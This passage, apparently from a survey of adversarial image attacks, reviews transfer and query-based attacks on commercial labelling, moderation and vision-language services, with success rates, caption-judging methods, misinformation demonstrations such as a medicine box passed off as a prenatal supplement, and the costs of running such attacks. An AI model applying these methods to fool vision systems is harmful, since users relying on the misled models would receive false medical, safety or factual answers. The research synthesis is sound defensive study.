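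Researchers also need to know how often a service labels unaltered images correctly. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), Alibaba's service gave an accepted label for 81.3% of unaltered images, Huawei's for 64.3%, Baidu's for 48.5% and Tencent's for 47.0%. One of the attacks in the comparison reduced Tencent's figure to 17.5%, removing about 63% of the correct answers. Its success rate was not 82.5%, because more than half of the images had failed before they were altered.

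*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested attacks on Baidu's service, which recognises over 100,000 categories. It measured how often the correct label was no longer ranked first and how often it dropped out of the top five, which is much harder to achieve. The paper's new attack beat the others by at least 5 percentage points on both measures, but the test used 60 pictures, so that lead could be as small as three pictures.

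### Laboratory findings on four live services

Mao and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer attacks on live services. They took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and altered each one in 180 ways, using different combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack. They sent the resulting 36,000 images to Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. To test attacks on gender classification, they made another 36,000 images from 200 photographs of faces and sent them to every service except Google, which doesn't offer it.

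The table gives average results for the ten object classes over 162 of the 180 designs. An attacker who chose a design at random could expect roughly these success rates.

| Service | Correct class missing from the answer | Surrogate's wrong class present in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

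The first column includes photographs that the service would have got wrong without an attack, so the true effect is somewhat smaller. At Alibaba, the wrong class appeared more often than the correct one disappeared, so some answers must have contained both. A customer's program might still have acted on the correct one. For faces, the average rates ranged from about 3% to 12%, depending on the service and whether the face was a man's or a woman's.

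Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, because the tests covered few classes and relied on handmade lists. The order also changes from one column to the other. Still, the choice of service accounted for about 64% of the variation in the misclassification rate and the type of attack for most of the rest, while the details of the surrogate mattered much less.

As in laboratory studies, attacks that change the picture in a single step transferred better than attacks that refine the change over many steps. The misclassification rate was about 7 percentage points higher for the basic one-step method than for its many-step version. Attacks designed to find the smallest possible change did worst, even though they are among the strongest when the attacker has full access to the target. Mao and colleagues suggest that such attacks rely too heavily on details of the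 surrogate.

Other findings from earlier work did not hold on the live services. One was that simpler surrogates are better. In attacks on object recognition, surrogates of three depths from one kind of network did equally well, while for another kind a middle depth beat both shallower and deeper ones. An earlier study had found that adversarial images made on one family of networks transferred to almost every other model, but no family stood out here. Pushing the surrogate's raw score for the wrong label further above the others had seemed to work in the laboratory, but it did not reliably help against the live services.

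No single scale of similarity between surrogate and target can explain how pretraining affected the attacks. Surrogates pretrained on a large image collection were more accurate, so they might be expected to resemble a commercial model more closely. Attacks prepared on them produced about 2 percentage points more matches but about 2 points fewer misclassifications.

The paper also disputes the earlier conclusion that targeted attacks almost never transfer, since every service returned the surrogate's wrong class at a rate clearly above zero. But its test was easier than the one on Clarifai. Mao and colleagues took whatever wrong class the surrogate reported as the target, even when the attack had not aimed at a particular class, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose targets far from the content of the photograph.

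The untargeted results should be read alongside a further experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which random noise fooled every service much more often than the crafted attacks did on average. They moved every colour value up or down at random by 10% of the range, about 25 steps, and tried new random patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they reached a limit. This method used no gradients. Google misclassified the resulting pictures 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%.

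The misclassification rate correlated strongly (above 0.8) with the overall size of the change to the picture, but only weakly with the largest change to any single value. Attacks that look for the smallest change may therefore have done poorly simply because they disturb the picture less. The correlation also suggests that much of the untargeted "transfer" in this study was ordinary sensitivity to disturbance, which Hosseini and colleagues had found with random specks in 2017.

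### Chosen labels since 2022

Targeted attacks are better evidence of transfer, because random noise is unlikely to produce a specific wrong label. They have also improved considerably. Liu, Peng and colleagues took 100 photographs and aimed each at five target labels, such as "parachute" and "cannon", with a perturbation budget of 16/255. With one surrogate model and no feedback from the services, the attacks succeeded 55% of the time on Google, 66.8% on Azure and 87% on Baidu. With several surrogates, the rates rose to 86%, 93% and 96%. The same images also misled several vision-language models.

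An attack counted as a success if the target or a near-synonym appeared anywhere in the list of labels. The researchers accepted some broad words, such as "snout" for "hippopotamus" from Google's service, though "snout" could fit photographs of many other animals. As a check, they sent unaltered photographs to Baidu, and none received a target label. They report no such check at Google or Azure, so some successes there may not have been caused by the attack. This is unlikely to explain most of them, since few ordinary photographs would be labelled as a parachute or a cannon.

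*Everywhere Attack* (2025) used the same kind of definition on 100 images and found Google's service much harder to fool than the research models usually studied. Google also had the lowest attack success rates in the tests by Liu, Peng and colleagues. High success on research models is therefore a poor predictor of success on a particular company's product.

### Moderation services

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) studied services that flag pornographic or violent pictures or recognise politicians. The tests covered Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Azure, although not every company offered all three functions. An attack counted as a success only if the service changed its verdict completely, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" didn't count.

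Their best-known result is a success rate of about 100% for what they call image processing attacks. The researchers added noise, removed the colour, reduced pictures to black and white dots, or brightened them by 10% to 80% of the full scale. At 80%, a colour value of 50 becomes 254. Unlike faint perturbations, these changes are visible to anyone who looks at the picture. For noise and brightening, the researchers kept increasing the strength until the service's result changed, which made a rate near 100% almost inevitable.

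Li and colleagues argue that visible damage matters less in content moderation, as long as viewers can still recognise what the image shows. But like the 2017 noise experiment, the 100% figure mainly measures how well the services cope with poor image quality.

Their other attacks used a second model to find the pixels that belonged to a person or a face, and concentrated the changes there. This model narrowed the search but was not a surrogate, since it did a different job from the service. One attack changed a growing number of scattered pixels. Another painted over the person with the average background colour, then restored as many pixels as it could without triggering the service again. The table shows the results for pornographic pictures, the only category that all five companies covered.

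| Service | Flagged before any change | Scattered pixels: success | Painting over and restoring: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95 of 100 | 13% | 46% |
| Google | 90 of 100 | 59% | 78% |
| Amazon | 84 of 100 | 50% | not reported |
| Alibaba | 67 of 100 | 12% | 36% |
| Azure | 54 of 100 | 91% | 80% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 90% for these selective attacks, but only 4 of its 27 combinations of attack, service and category reached that level.

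The first column may be more troubling for a platform. The researchers discarded pictures that a service had failed to flag, which is the right way to measure an attack. But in their original sample, Azure missed 46 of 100 unaltered pornographic pictures, and Google and Baidu flagged only about 30 of 100 violent ones. Someone with several pictures to choose from hardly needed an attack in 2019. These results are too old to show how the services perform today.

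### Surrogates with a few queries

A transfer attack needs few queries but may fail, and without feedback the attacker can't correct it. Several groups therefore use surrogate models to generate a change to the image, then query the service and use its response to decide what to try next.

Juuti and colleagues applied this to targeted attacks. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they started from a picture with the target label, but took the direction of each change from a group of surrogates instead of estimating it from the service's scores. Against one research model, with up to 1,000 queries per picture, the success rate rose from 2% with one surrogate to 69% with ten.

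The test on Google Cloud Vision used labsix's photograph of skiers and the same perturbation budget, with "Canidae", the dog family, as the target. The attack needed about 500 queries on average. The researchers estimated that the earlier attack had used about 20,000, based on the number of gradient estimates it had made. The fortyfold saving is only a rough indication because it rests on one photograph and an estimated query count for the older method.

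Google's service also changed during the work. In March 2019, labsix's altered picture from 2017 no longer fooled it. In January 2019, Juuti and colleagues had succeeded with about 400 queries and a perturbation budget of 5% of the range. By May they were using 10% and about 500 queries. A finished adversarial picture can evidently stop working when a vendor updates its model, but the method for producing such pictures still worked with somewhat more queries and a larger perturbation.

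Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced the search much further. They gave each of 20 surrogates a weight and computed a change to the picture that fooled the weighted group. If that failed against the service, they raised and lowered one weight, computed a new picture for each version, and kept the version that worked better. The attacker therefore searches over 20 weights instead of more than 100,000 colour values. On three research models, the attack produced a chosen wrong label for 96% to nearly 100% of pictures, with an average of 3 queries or fewer.

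On Google Cloud Vision, they attempted only untargeted attacks. They took 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly, changed each colour value by at most 12 steps, and altered the top label in 91% of cases with an average of 2.9 queries. An earlier method needed 8 in a similar experiment. The first query uses equal weights for the surrogates, and trying one adjustment to those weights takes two more. An average of 2.9 leaves little room for searching, so the result mainly shows how well the initial pictures transferred.

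The goal was also far easier than producing a chosen label, since any new top label counted, even a correct one. The 2.9 queries therefore aren't comparable to the 500 that Juuti and colleagues needed to turn skiers into a dog-like animal. A fairer comparison is with the label-only attack of 2026 described earlier, which used no surrogates, counted success in much the same way and had a similar budget. It changed Google's top label every time, in an average of 19 queries.

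Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a varied set of surrogates, which is easy to assemble for image classification but not for every task. For each photograph, they prepared a series of targeted versions in advance and tried them in turn on six research models that returned only a label. Five models gave the chosen label for nearly every photograph. The sixth, which had a very different design from most of the surrogates, did so for 18% of photographs at the first attempt and 63% by the end of the series.

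## Attacks on captions and open-ended image descriptions

Many sentences can describe the same photograph correctly, as Gemini's two answers about the scones showed, so an attack that changes only the wording of a caption has not succeeded.

Vision-language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same image and question can produce different answers even without an attack. Researchers who ask only once can't be sure that the attack caused a wrong answer. The result also depends on the question, because a model may describe an image well in general but give a wrong answer about one detail.

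An attacker usually gets no scores either. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on captions by what the attacker can see. In this scheme, a gray-box attacker can inspect only the vision encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers that a language model then turns into words. A black-box attacker sees at most the probability of each word in the answer, and in the hardest case only the answer itself.

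### The first attacks on captions

Early researchers avoided having to judge a caption's meaning by requiring exact wording. Show-and-Fool, an attack from 2017, altered a picture so that a captioning model would produce a sentence the attacker had written. The model produced that exact sentence 95.8% of the time. But the attack required full access to the model, which outsiders don't have with a commercial service.

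In later gray-box attacks, the attacker often wrote a target sentence, generated a picture to match it, and altered the original photograph until the encoder produced similar embeddings for both images. Zeng and colleagues point out that the model could then describe a minor feature of the generated picture and omit the content the attacker wanted. They call this semantic loss, and they avoided it by comparing the model's captions directly with the target sentence.

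The attack requires no access to the target model beyond its output text. In the first stage, the attacker picks a theme, such as photography, and searches for related words that the model already comes close to using for the picture, such as "camera" or "phone". The attacker then builds the target sentence from those words, because they should be easier to make the model output than unrelated ones. In the second stage, a surrogate model estimates which parts of the picture matter most for that sentence, so that the attack can change only those parts.

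The third stage is an evolutionary search. The attacker keeps a set of altered images that differ slightly from one another and combines them to make new ones. A new image replaces an old one if its caption is at least as close to the target.

This requires a way to turn a sentence into a number. Zeng and colleagues count the words that the caption shares with the wanted text, allowing synonyms. If m words match, the caption has t words and the wanted text has r, then

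precision = m/t and recall = m/r.

An eight-word caption that shares four words with a five-word target has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8. The final score combines the two and subtracts a penalty if the matching words are in a different order. This gives the attacker a score that the model doesn't provide, but it is coarse. Many small changes to a picture leave the caption unchanged, so the attacker learns little from those queries.

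Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on two freely available captioning models and found it stronger than existing gray-box attacks. They limited the average change across the picture, whereas most of the studies described so far limit the largest change to any colour value. The work shows that text alone can guide an attack, but neither model was a commercial service, so it does not show how well the attack works on a commercial product.

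### Borrowing the meaning of another picture

The attacks that succeeded on commercial models gave up dictating sentences. The attacker chooses a second photograph as the target and alters the first until several freely available encoders produce similar numbers for both. Zhang and colleagues express this as a search for the picture x that makes

Σ sim(f(x), f(t))

as large as possible, while no colour value moves further from the original than the perturbation budget allows. Here t is the target picture, f is one of the surrogate encoders, and the sum covers all of them. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The attacker then sends the result to the commercial model, as in the transfer attacks on labelling services. If the attack works, the model describes the first picture in whatever words it would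 have used for the second.

For some time this worked poorly. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined commercial models' replies when earlier attacks failed and found that many were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". For two of these attacks, about three-quarters of the failures on Google's Gemini 2.0 produced vague replies, compared with 13% and 21% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models had apparently detected something unusual in the image but could not identify it.

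The researchers concluded that the changes lacked recognisable detail. Their own attack repeatedly picks a random part of the image and makes it resemble the target, so details of the target build up across the image. Matching only the whole images gave the closest match on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models. An attack can evidently fit its surrogates too well, as it can with labelling services.

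In March 2025, this attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and on 94% against OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its success rate was 78% against Gemini 2.0, but only 29% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 37% against Claude 3.7.

These figures are for a perturbation budget of 16/255. At 8/255, the rate was still 82% for GPT-4o but fell to 46% for Gemini 2.0 and 5% for Claude 3.5. At 4/255, it was 26%, 11% and 1%, respectively.

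### How a second model scores the captions

To produce such figures, researchers have the commercial model caption both the altered picture and the target picture. They then give the two captions, without the pictures, to another language model, often GPT-4o, which rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the rating passes a cut-off. This makes it practical to score thousands of answers, and it doesn't penalise a model for its style, since both captions come from the same model.

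Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) published their instructions to the judge in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. ("MLLM" stands for "multimodal large language model", which here means a vision-language model.) They told the judge to focus on the main subject and ignore fine details. Nearly identical captions get 1.0, captions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details get 0.5 to 0.7, and captions that share only a general theme get 0.3 to 0.5.

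Most recent papers use a cut-off of 0.5, but Li, Zhao and colleagues used 0.3. If their judge worked on a similar scale, some of their successes were captions that shared the target's theme but not its subject. They also report a stricter measure, for which they gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the altered picture's caption. For GPT-4o, at least one keyword matched in 82% of cases, at least half in 54%, and all in 13%. The success rate for the same altered pictures therefore ranges from 13% to 95%, depending on how much of the target's meaning the caption has to convey.

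Unrelated captions seldom pass the 0.5 cut-off by chance. Wang and colleagues included an older attack that barely works on modern models, and it serves as a rough control. None of its 1,000 pictures passed on any of six commercial models.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested four weak attacks on 100 pictures. These attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except Google's open model Gemma 3, where they succeeded 9% to 16% of the time. The strongest attack in the paper reached 28% on Gemma 3, but some of those successes probably had nothing to do with the attack.

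### Commercial models in 2026

In a May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested a new attack on six commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of original and target images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They also ran the March 2025 attack on the same models. The table shows results for both attacks at the usual cut-off of 0.5. For the newer attack, it also shows results at 0.8, a cut-off that requires the same subject and closely related descriptions.

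| Model | Attack of March 2025, cut-off 0.5 | Attack of May 2026, cut-off 0.5 | Attack of May 2026, cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% | 30.7% |

At a cut-off of 0.9, the newer attack succeeded only 3% to 21% of the time. That cut-off is probably too strict, because a model captioning the same unaltered photograph twice won't always produce near-identical captions. A cut-off of 0.5 is reasonable for testing whether the model misidentified the subject, but too lenient if the attacker needs the caption to contain a specific false detail.

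Yuan and colleagues tested a different attack the same month, on 15 models from seven companies, again with 1,000 pairs and a cut-off of 0.5. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 72.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. With one surrogate instead of three, its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell to 6%.

They also tested versions of three models that reason at length before answering, and found hardly any difference. The rate was 46.1% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning, 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Li, Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern a year earlier with Claude 3.7, at 35% with extended reasoning and 37% without. Both groups suggest that the damage happens when the encoder processes the picture. The model then reasons in text, which can't correct what the encoder has misread.

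More recent models were still vulnerable in August 2026. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five of them with 1,000 pairs of pictures each in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, published in October. Their attack matches the pictures as wholes and part by part, and gives less weight to parts of one picture that have no good counterpart in the other. It succeeded 81.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra and 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna. The average was 66.7%.

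All these tests used small images, 224 by 224 pixels, and most limited captions to 20 or 25 words. A caption that short has room for little besides the main subject. A longer description might also have mentioned features of the original photograph, and a reader could then have noticed the contradiction.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The papers with the best-known attack results differ in scoring, pictures and attacks as well as in the models they tested, so the apparent fall in those results doesn't show that commercial models have steadily become more robust. The results were 94–95% on OpenAI's models in a paper published in March 2025, 69–77% on Claude in May 2026, and an average of 66.7% in October 2026.

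Scoring alone can account for a difference this large. The March 2025 attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of images in its inventors' tests, which used a cut-off of 0.3. When Wang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o with 1,000 pairs, the success rate was 68.1% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 22.4% at 0.8.

The choice of pictures also affects the measured success rate. On six slightly older commercial models, the attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded 85.5% of the time with 100 image pairs but 75.0% with 1,000. The difference is probably because the 100 pairs were easier, since two rival attacks also did about 10 percentage points better on them. The researchers had used those pairs to choose their attack's settings, which might also have raised its success rate.

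When researchers use the same cut-off and the same kind of pictures, their measurements agree well. Three groups ran the March 2025 attack on GPT-5.4 and found success rates of 21.9%, 23.0% and 23.4%. So most of the spread in the 2026 results on that model, from 44.5% to 67.2%, comes from differences between the attacks, which improved within a few months.

Models are compared most fairly on the same attack and images, and the results then differ by company. In the table above, GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 was harder to fool than Gemini 2.5, with either attack. Claude 4.7 was easier to fool than Claude 4.6. Claude also seems to have lost its early advantage. The March 2025 attack succeeded on 37% of images with Claude 3.7 at the lenient cut-off, and on 44.2% with Claude 4.6 at the stricter one.

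Jia and colleagues also tested more recent versions. Their attack succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and between 55.7% and 61.4% of the time on the GPT-5.6 models. The rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The success rates of a strong rival attack changed in the same directions. Companies sell models of several sizes under similar version numbers, so size may explain part of these differences. None of the comparisons suggests that an ordinary upgrade stops these attacks.

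### False answers about history and people

Caption similarity is only a proxy for harm. Zhang and colleagues instead tested whether altered images would lead production models to give users false information. They deliberately used a basic type of attack known for about ten years, reasoning that if the simplest method works, a better one will work at least as well. Their perturbation budget was usually 8/255, half that of the caption studies.

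One experiment used photographs of eight well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz. The researchers altered each photograph so that encoders would associate it with the words "fake news". They then asked each of six models five times whether each photograph was authentic, for 40 answers per model. Another language model sorted the answers.

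A second experiment used photographs of ten public figures. The researchers altered each photograph to make its encoding resemble that of each of the other nine people in turn, which gave 90 pairings. They then asked four models who was in the picture. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because those models refuse to identify people.

| Model | Historical photograph declared fake | Chosen wrong person named | Right person not named |
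|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

The Gemini row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the historical photographs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people.

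Even the most resistant models often gave a dangerous answer. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the picture fake at least once in five tries. One user who asks Claude once might get a correct answer, while the next gets a denial of the same event. But the rates come from only eight photographs, and the five answers about each photograph are not independent tests.

The first column is also hard to interpret because the photographs really had been altered. In one example, ChatGPT replied that the moon-landing picture appeared "altered / synthetic". A model could have given the same reply because it detected the faint pattern in the picture, without associating the picture with fake news. The effect on a user who asks whether the event happened might be equally bad in either case. Comparing the results with those for photographs altered by the same amount towards a neutral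 target would help to separate the two explanations.

The results for people don't have this problem, since noticing an alteration wouldn't lead a model to name one particular wrong person out of nine. Grok named the chosen person in 49 of 90 pairings but failed to name the correct person in 86, which again shows that hiding something is easier than replacing it with a chosen alternative. The 86 include every answer without the correct name, so the model didn't necessarily name someone else confidently in each case. Success also varied considerably with whether the two people shared attributes such as gender and race.

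Zhang and colleagues then tried a more harmful version. They took a screenshot of a news article about a drug arrest and altered it to resemble a photograph of a famous businessman unconnected to the case. When asked who the article was about, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named the businessman all five times. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick didn't name the businessman, but they didn't identify the real subject either.

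Refusing to identify faces thus protected two of these models, although their makers probably did not introduce the rule to defend against adversarial images. The rule doesn't help with other subjects, as the historical photographs show.

Giving a model web access may not help much either. When the researchers ran an altered portrait of one politician through Google's reverse image search, it returned results about the person whose photograph was the target. For another altered portrait, Google, Yandex and Bing all returned only generic results. A model that checks a picture with reverse image search could therefore find results that seem to confirm its mistake.

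### Medicines, mushrooms and watches

Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of the packaging for Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. They then asked whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, said it was in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and warned against it. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, so the alteration would have been easier to see.

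In another example, a user posted a photograph of a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, and recommended picking it. The researchers had altered the photograph so that a model would mistake the mushroom for an edible oyster mushroom. When a second user asked Grok to check the recommendation, Grok agreed with it. A person asking such a question would have little reason to compare the answer with the picture, since somebody who could recognise a death cap would not need to ask.

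Product comparisons were vulnerable too. Every model recommended a $440 watch over a lesser-known one that sells for about $50. After the researchers altered the photograph of the cheaper watch to resemble a Rolex, every model preferred it. The researchers also replaced one product on a page of smartwatches with an altered picture of a watch made of sweets. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, recommended that product as "more premium" than the others.

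An attacker could also damage a competitor. All six models chose an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung. The researchers then altered the Apple photograph to resemble a toy watch, using a perturbation budget of only 4/255, and most of the models switched to the Samsung. These are individual demonstrations with hand-picked pictures, so they don't show how often a dishonest seller would succeed with an arbitrary product.

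In tests of content rules, image-generating models that had refused every request involving the original pictures accepted 70% to 100% of the same requests after the researchers altered the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues warned Grok's maker, xAI, before publishing. They regard their success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could discard pictures that failed and use only those that worked. This argument is fair for an attacker who controls the picture and can predict the question, but it is weaker when the user decides what to ask, because an attack that works for one question may fail for another.

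### Where the attacks fail

Prominent text in a picture makes these attacks harder. Many vision-language models read text well, and the words on a medicine box or in a headline can contradict what the alteration suggests. That is why the attack on the Roaccutane packaging needed such a large budget. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model.

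Altering the whole screenshot worked much better, even against contradictory text. Zhang and colleagues report that for a second article, whose title named the right person, every model except Llama 4 Maverick gave the wrong name each time. But when they asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline correctly and found the full article on the web. The model could still read the text but used it only when the question drew attention to it.

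Text causes problems in target images too. The attack by Wang and colleagues struggled when the target contained dense text and the original image had strong contrasting textures, such as bold black and white patterns. The attack relies on establishing the target's broad layout before filling in the detail, and a page of small print has little broad layout.

Detailed answers can expose an attack. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes so that a model would mistake them for Nike Air Jordans, and Grok recommended them over new ones. But it also called them Air Jordans, which anyone looking at the picture could see was wrong. In another test, they altered a photograph of the painkiller Tylenol so that a model would mistake it for Roaccutane. Grok warned that it could severely harm a baby, then discussed Roaccutane by name. A user who received only the warning would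 have had no sign that Grok had misidentified the drug. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging models to describe what is in the picture, so that users can check the description against it.

Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the alterations tend to leave faint shapes that an attentive viewer can notice in a high-resolution picture. Zhang and colleagues think these traces may partly explain why the attacks transfer so well, since shapes that a person can make out are likely to affect many different models. If so, an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling more models and escaping notice. An attacker spreading a rumour might accept being noticed by some viewers, because the rumour can still spread.

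## Query budgets, rate limits and the cost of an attack

The attacks described so far need anywhere from one query to several million. Whether an attack is practical depends partly on the service's rules, which people often loosely call "rate limits" even though they work in different ways. A rate limit caps the queries per second or minute, which slows an attack down. A quota caps the total over a day or a month. Under per-query pricing, the attacker pays for each query, and suspension ends the account's access.

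### Slowing an attack and stopping it

Azure's free tier allows 20 transactions a minute, according to Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools API Frequently Asked Questions*, and 5,000 a month, according to Microsoft's *Distill actionable information from images and videos*. In the 2018 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the median targeted attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker could see every score. At 20 a minute, that many queries would take nine hours and 38 minutes, but the monthly allowance would run out after four hours and ten minutes. An attacker who stayed on the free tier would therefore not finish until the third month.

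A rate limit on its own doesn't fix a total. If a service accepts r queries per second and the attacker has D seconds, the attacker can send at most

N = r × D

queries. At one query a second, a day is enough for 86,400. That would cover the 11,550 queries above but not the 2.7 million that the same researchers needed when they could see only the top label. An attacker without a deadline can simply wait longer, and N grows with the wait.

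Some attackers do have deadlines. Somebody who wants a model to misdescribe a news photograph probably has a few hours before interest fades, while a dishonest seller can spend weeks on one product picture. The vendor may also update its model, as Google did after labsix made its picture of skiers. An update is more likely during an attack that takes a month than during one that takes an afternoon.

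Suspension works differently because it depends on what the vendor notices. If a vendor closes an account after 500 queries, the attacker gets 500 queries from it, whatever their speed. A rate limit can help by giving the vendor time to react. If a vendor reviews suspicious accounts once an hour, it would have nine chances to stop an attack of 11,550 queries sent at 20 a minute. At 50 a second, the attack could finish in less than four minutes, before any review.

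### Published limits and prices

Google and Amazon both call their per-minute and per-second limits "quotas", though in effect they are rate limits. In August 2026, Google Cloud allowed each project (the unit in which customers organise and pay for their work) 1,800 label detections a minute by default. A request can contain up to 16 images, but Google counts each image separately towards this limit, so larger requests don't increase the number of images a customer can label per minute. Google usually blocks requests over the limit. The only daily cap among the published Cloud Vision limits applies to batch requests for Product Search, a different feature.

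Google says it sets these limits to keep access fair between customers and to protect against sudden overloads. Such a limit has to be high enough for a busy customer, and the volume that would overload a data centre is unrelated to the number of queries an attack needs.

Amazon sets its limits per account, per region and per type of operation. In November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* listed a limit of 50 requests a second for one group of image operations in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and 5 a second in the other regions. For a second group, the limits were 100 and 25. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, an independent list, gives 50 a second for labelling and for moderation, and 100 for detecting and comparing faces.

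Microsoft's paid tier for Azure's image analysis allowed 20 transactions a second in May 2026. Customers can ask all three companies to raise their default limits. Microsoft asks for a brief business justification for a limit of 50 a second or more, and Google reviews any request for a limit above a set maximum before approving or refusing it.

The table shows these limits with the prices for labelling. The Amazon prices are from July 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Rekognition pricing*), and the Google prices are from September 2025 (Google Cloud, *Cloud Vision pricing*).

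| Service | Default limit for labelling | Price for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 1,800 images a minute per project | first 1,000 a month free, then $1.50 per 1,000, falling to $1.00 above 5 million |
| Amazon Rekognition | 50 or 5 images a second per account, depending on region | $1.00 per 1,000 for the first million a month, then $0.80, with further reductions above 5 million |
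| Azure image analysis, paid tier | 20 transactions a second | depends on volume and the customer's agreement |
| Azure image analysis, free tier | 20 transactions a minute | 5,000 a month free |

All three charge by feature as well as by image, so an attacker who needs only one kind of answer pays only for that kind. Microsoft, for example, counts a request for tags, faces and adult content in one picture as three transactions, and puts captions in a different price group from tags. Google normally charges $1.50 per 1,000 images to check for explicit content, but the check is free for customers who also pay for labels.

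Free allowances lower the cost further. AWS offers new customers up to $200 in credits, which would pay for labelling 200,000 images at $1.00 per 1,000.

Companies usually price vision-language models by the token, a small unit of text or image data, so the cost of a query depends on the size of the picture and the length of the answer. In 2026, OpenAI listed its chat-latest model at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Suppose that a picture and a question come to 1,000 tokens and the answer to 50. The query then costs

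1,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 50 × $30/1,000,000 = $0.0065,

or $6.50 per 1,000 queries. The token counts are only assumptions, but on those assumptions a query to a general model costs several times as much as a label from Google or Amazon. A longer answer raises the price quickly, because output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens. An attacker who asks for a single word therefore pays less than one who asks for a paragraph.

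### What the 2018 attacks would cost

Ilyas and colleagues treated a query limit as a stand-in for other limits, such as time or money. Their example was Clarifai's service for detecting sexual content, which gave customers 2,500 free predictions and then charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000. They estimated that a million-query attack would cost $2,400. Their main experiments had no such costs because they ran the classifier themselves.

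The same prices can be applied to their median query counts. For the attack that sees every score, the bill is

(11,550 − 2,500) × $2.40/1,000 = $21.72.

The table gives this calculation for all three versions of the attack, then repeats it with Amazon's prices and limit of 50 images a second, ignoring the free allowance.

| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Time at 1 a second | Cost at Clarifai's 2018 price | Time at 50 a second | Cost at Amazon's 2026 price |
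|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score | 11,550 | 3.2 hours | $22 | 4 minutes | $12 |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | 13.8 hours | $113 | 17 minutes | $50 |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | 31 days | $6,474 | 15 hours | $2,360 |

At today's rate limits, even the slowest of these attacks would finish within a day, except in the regions where Amazon allows only 5 images a second, where it would take about six days. For the label-only version, price is a greater obstacle than time, though $2,360 is not much for someone with a strong reason to get one particular picture past a filter.

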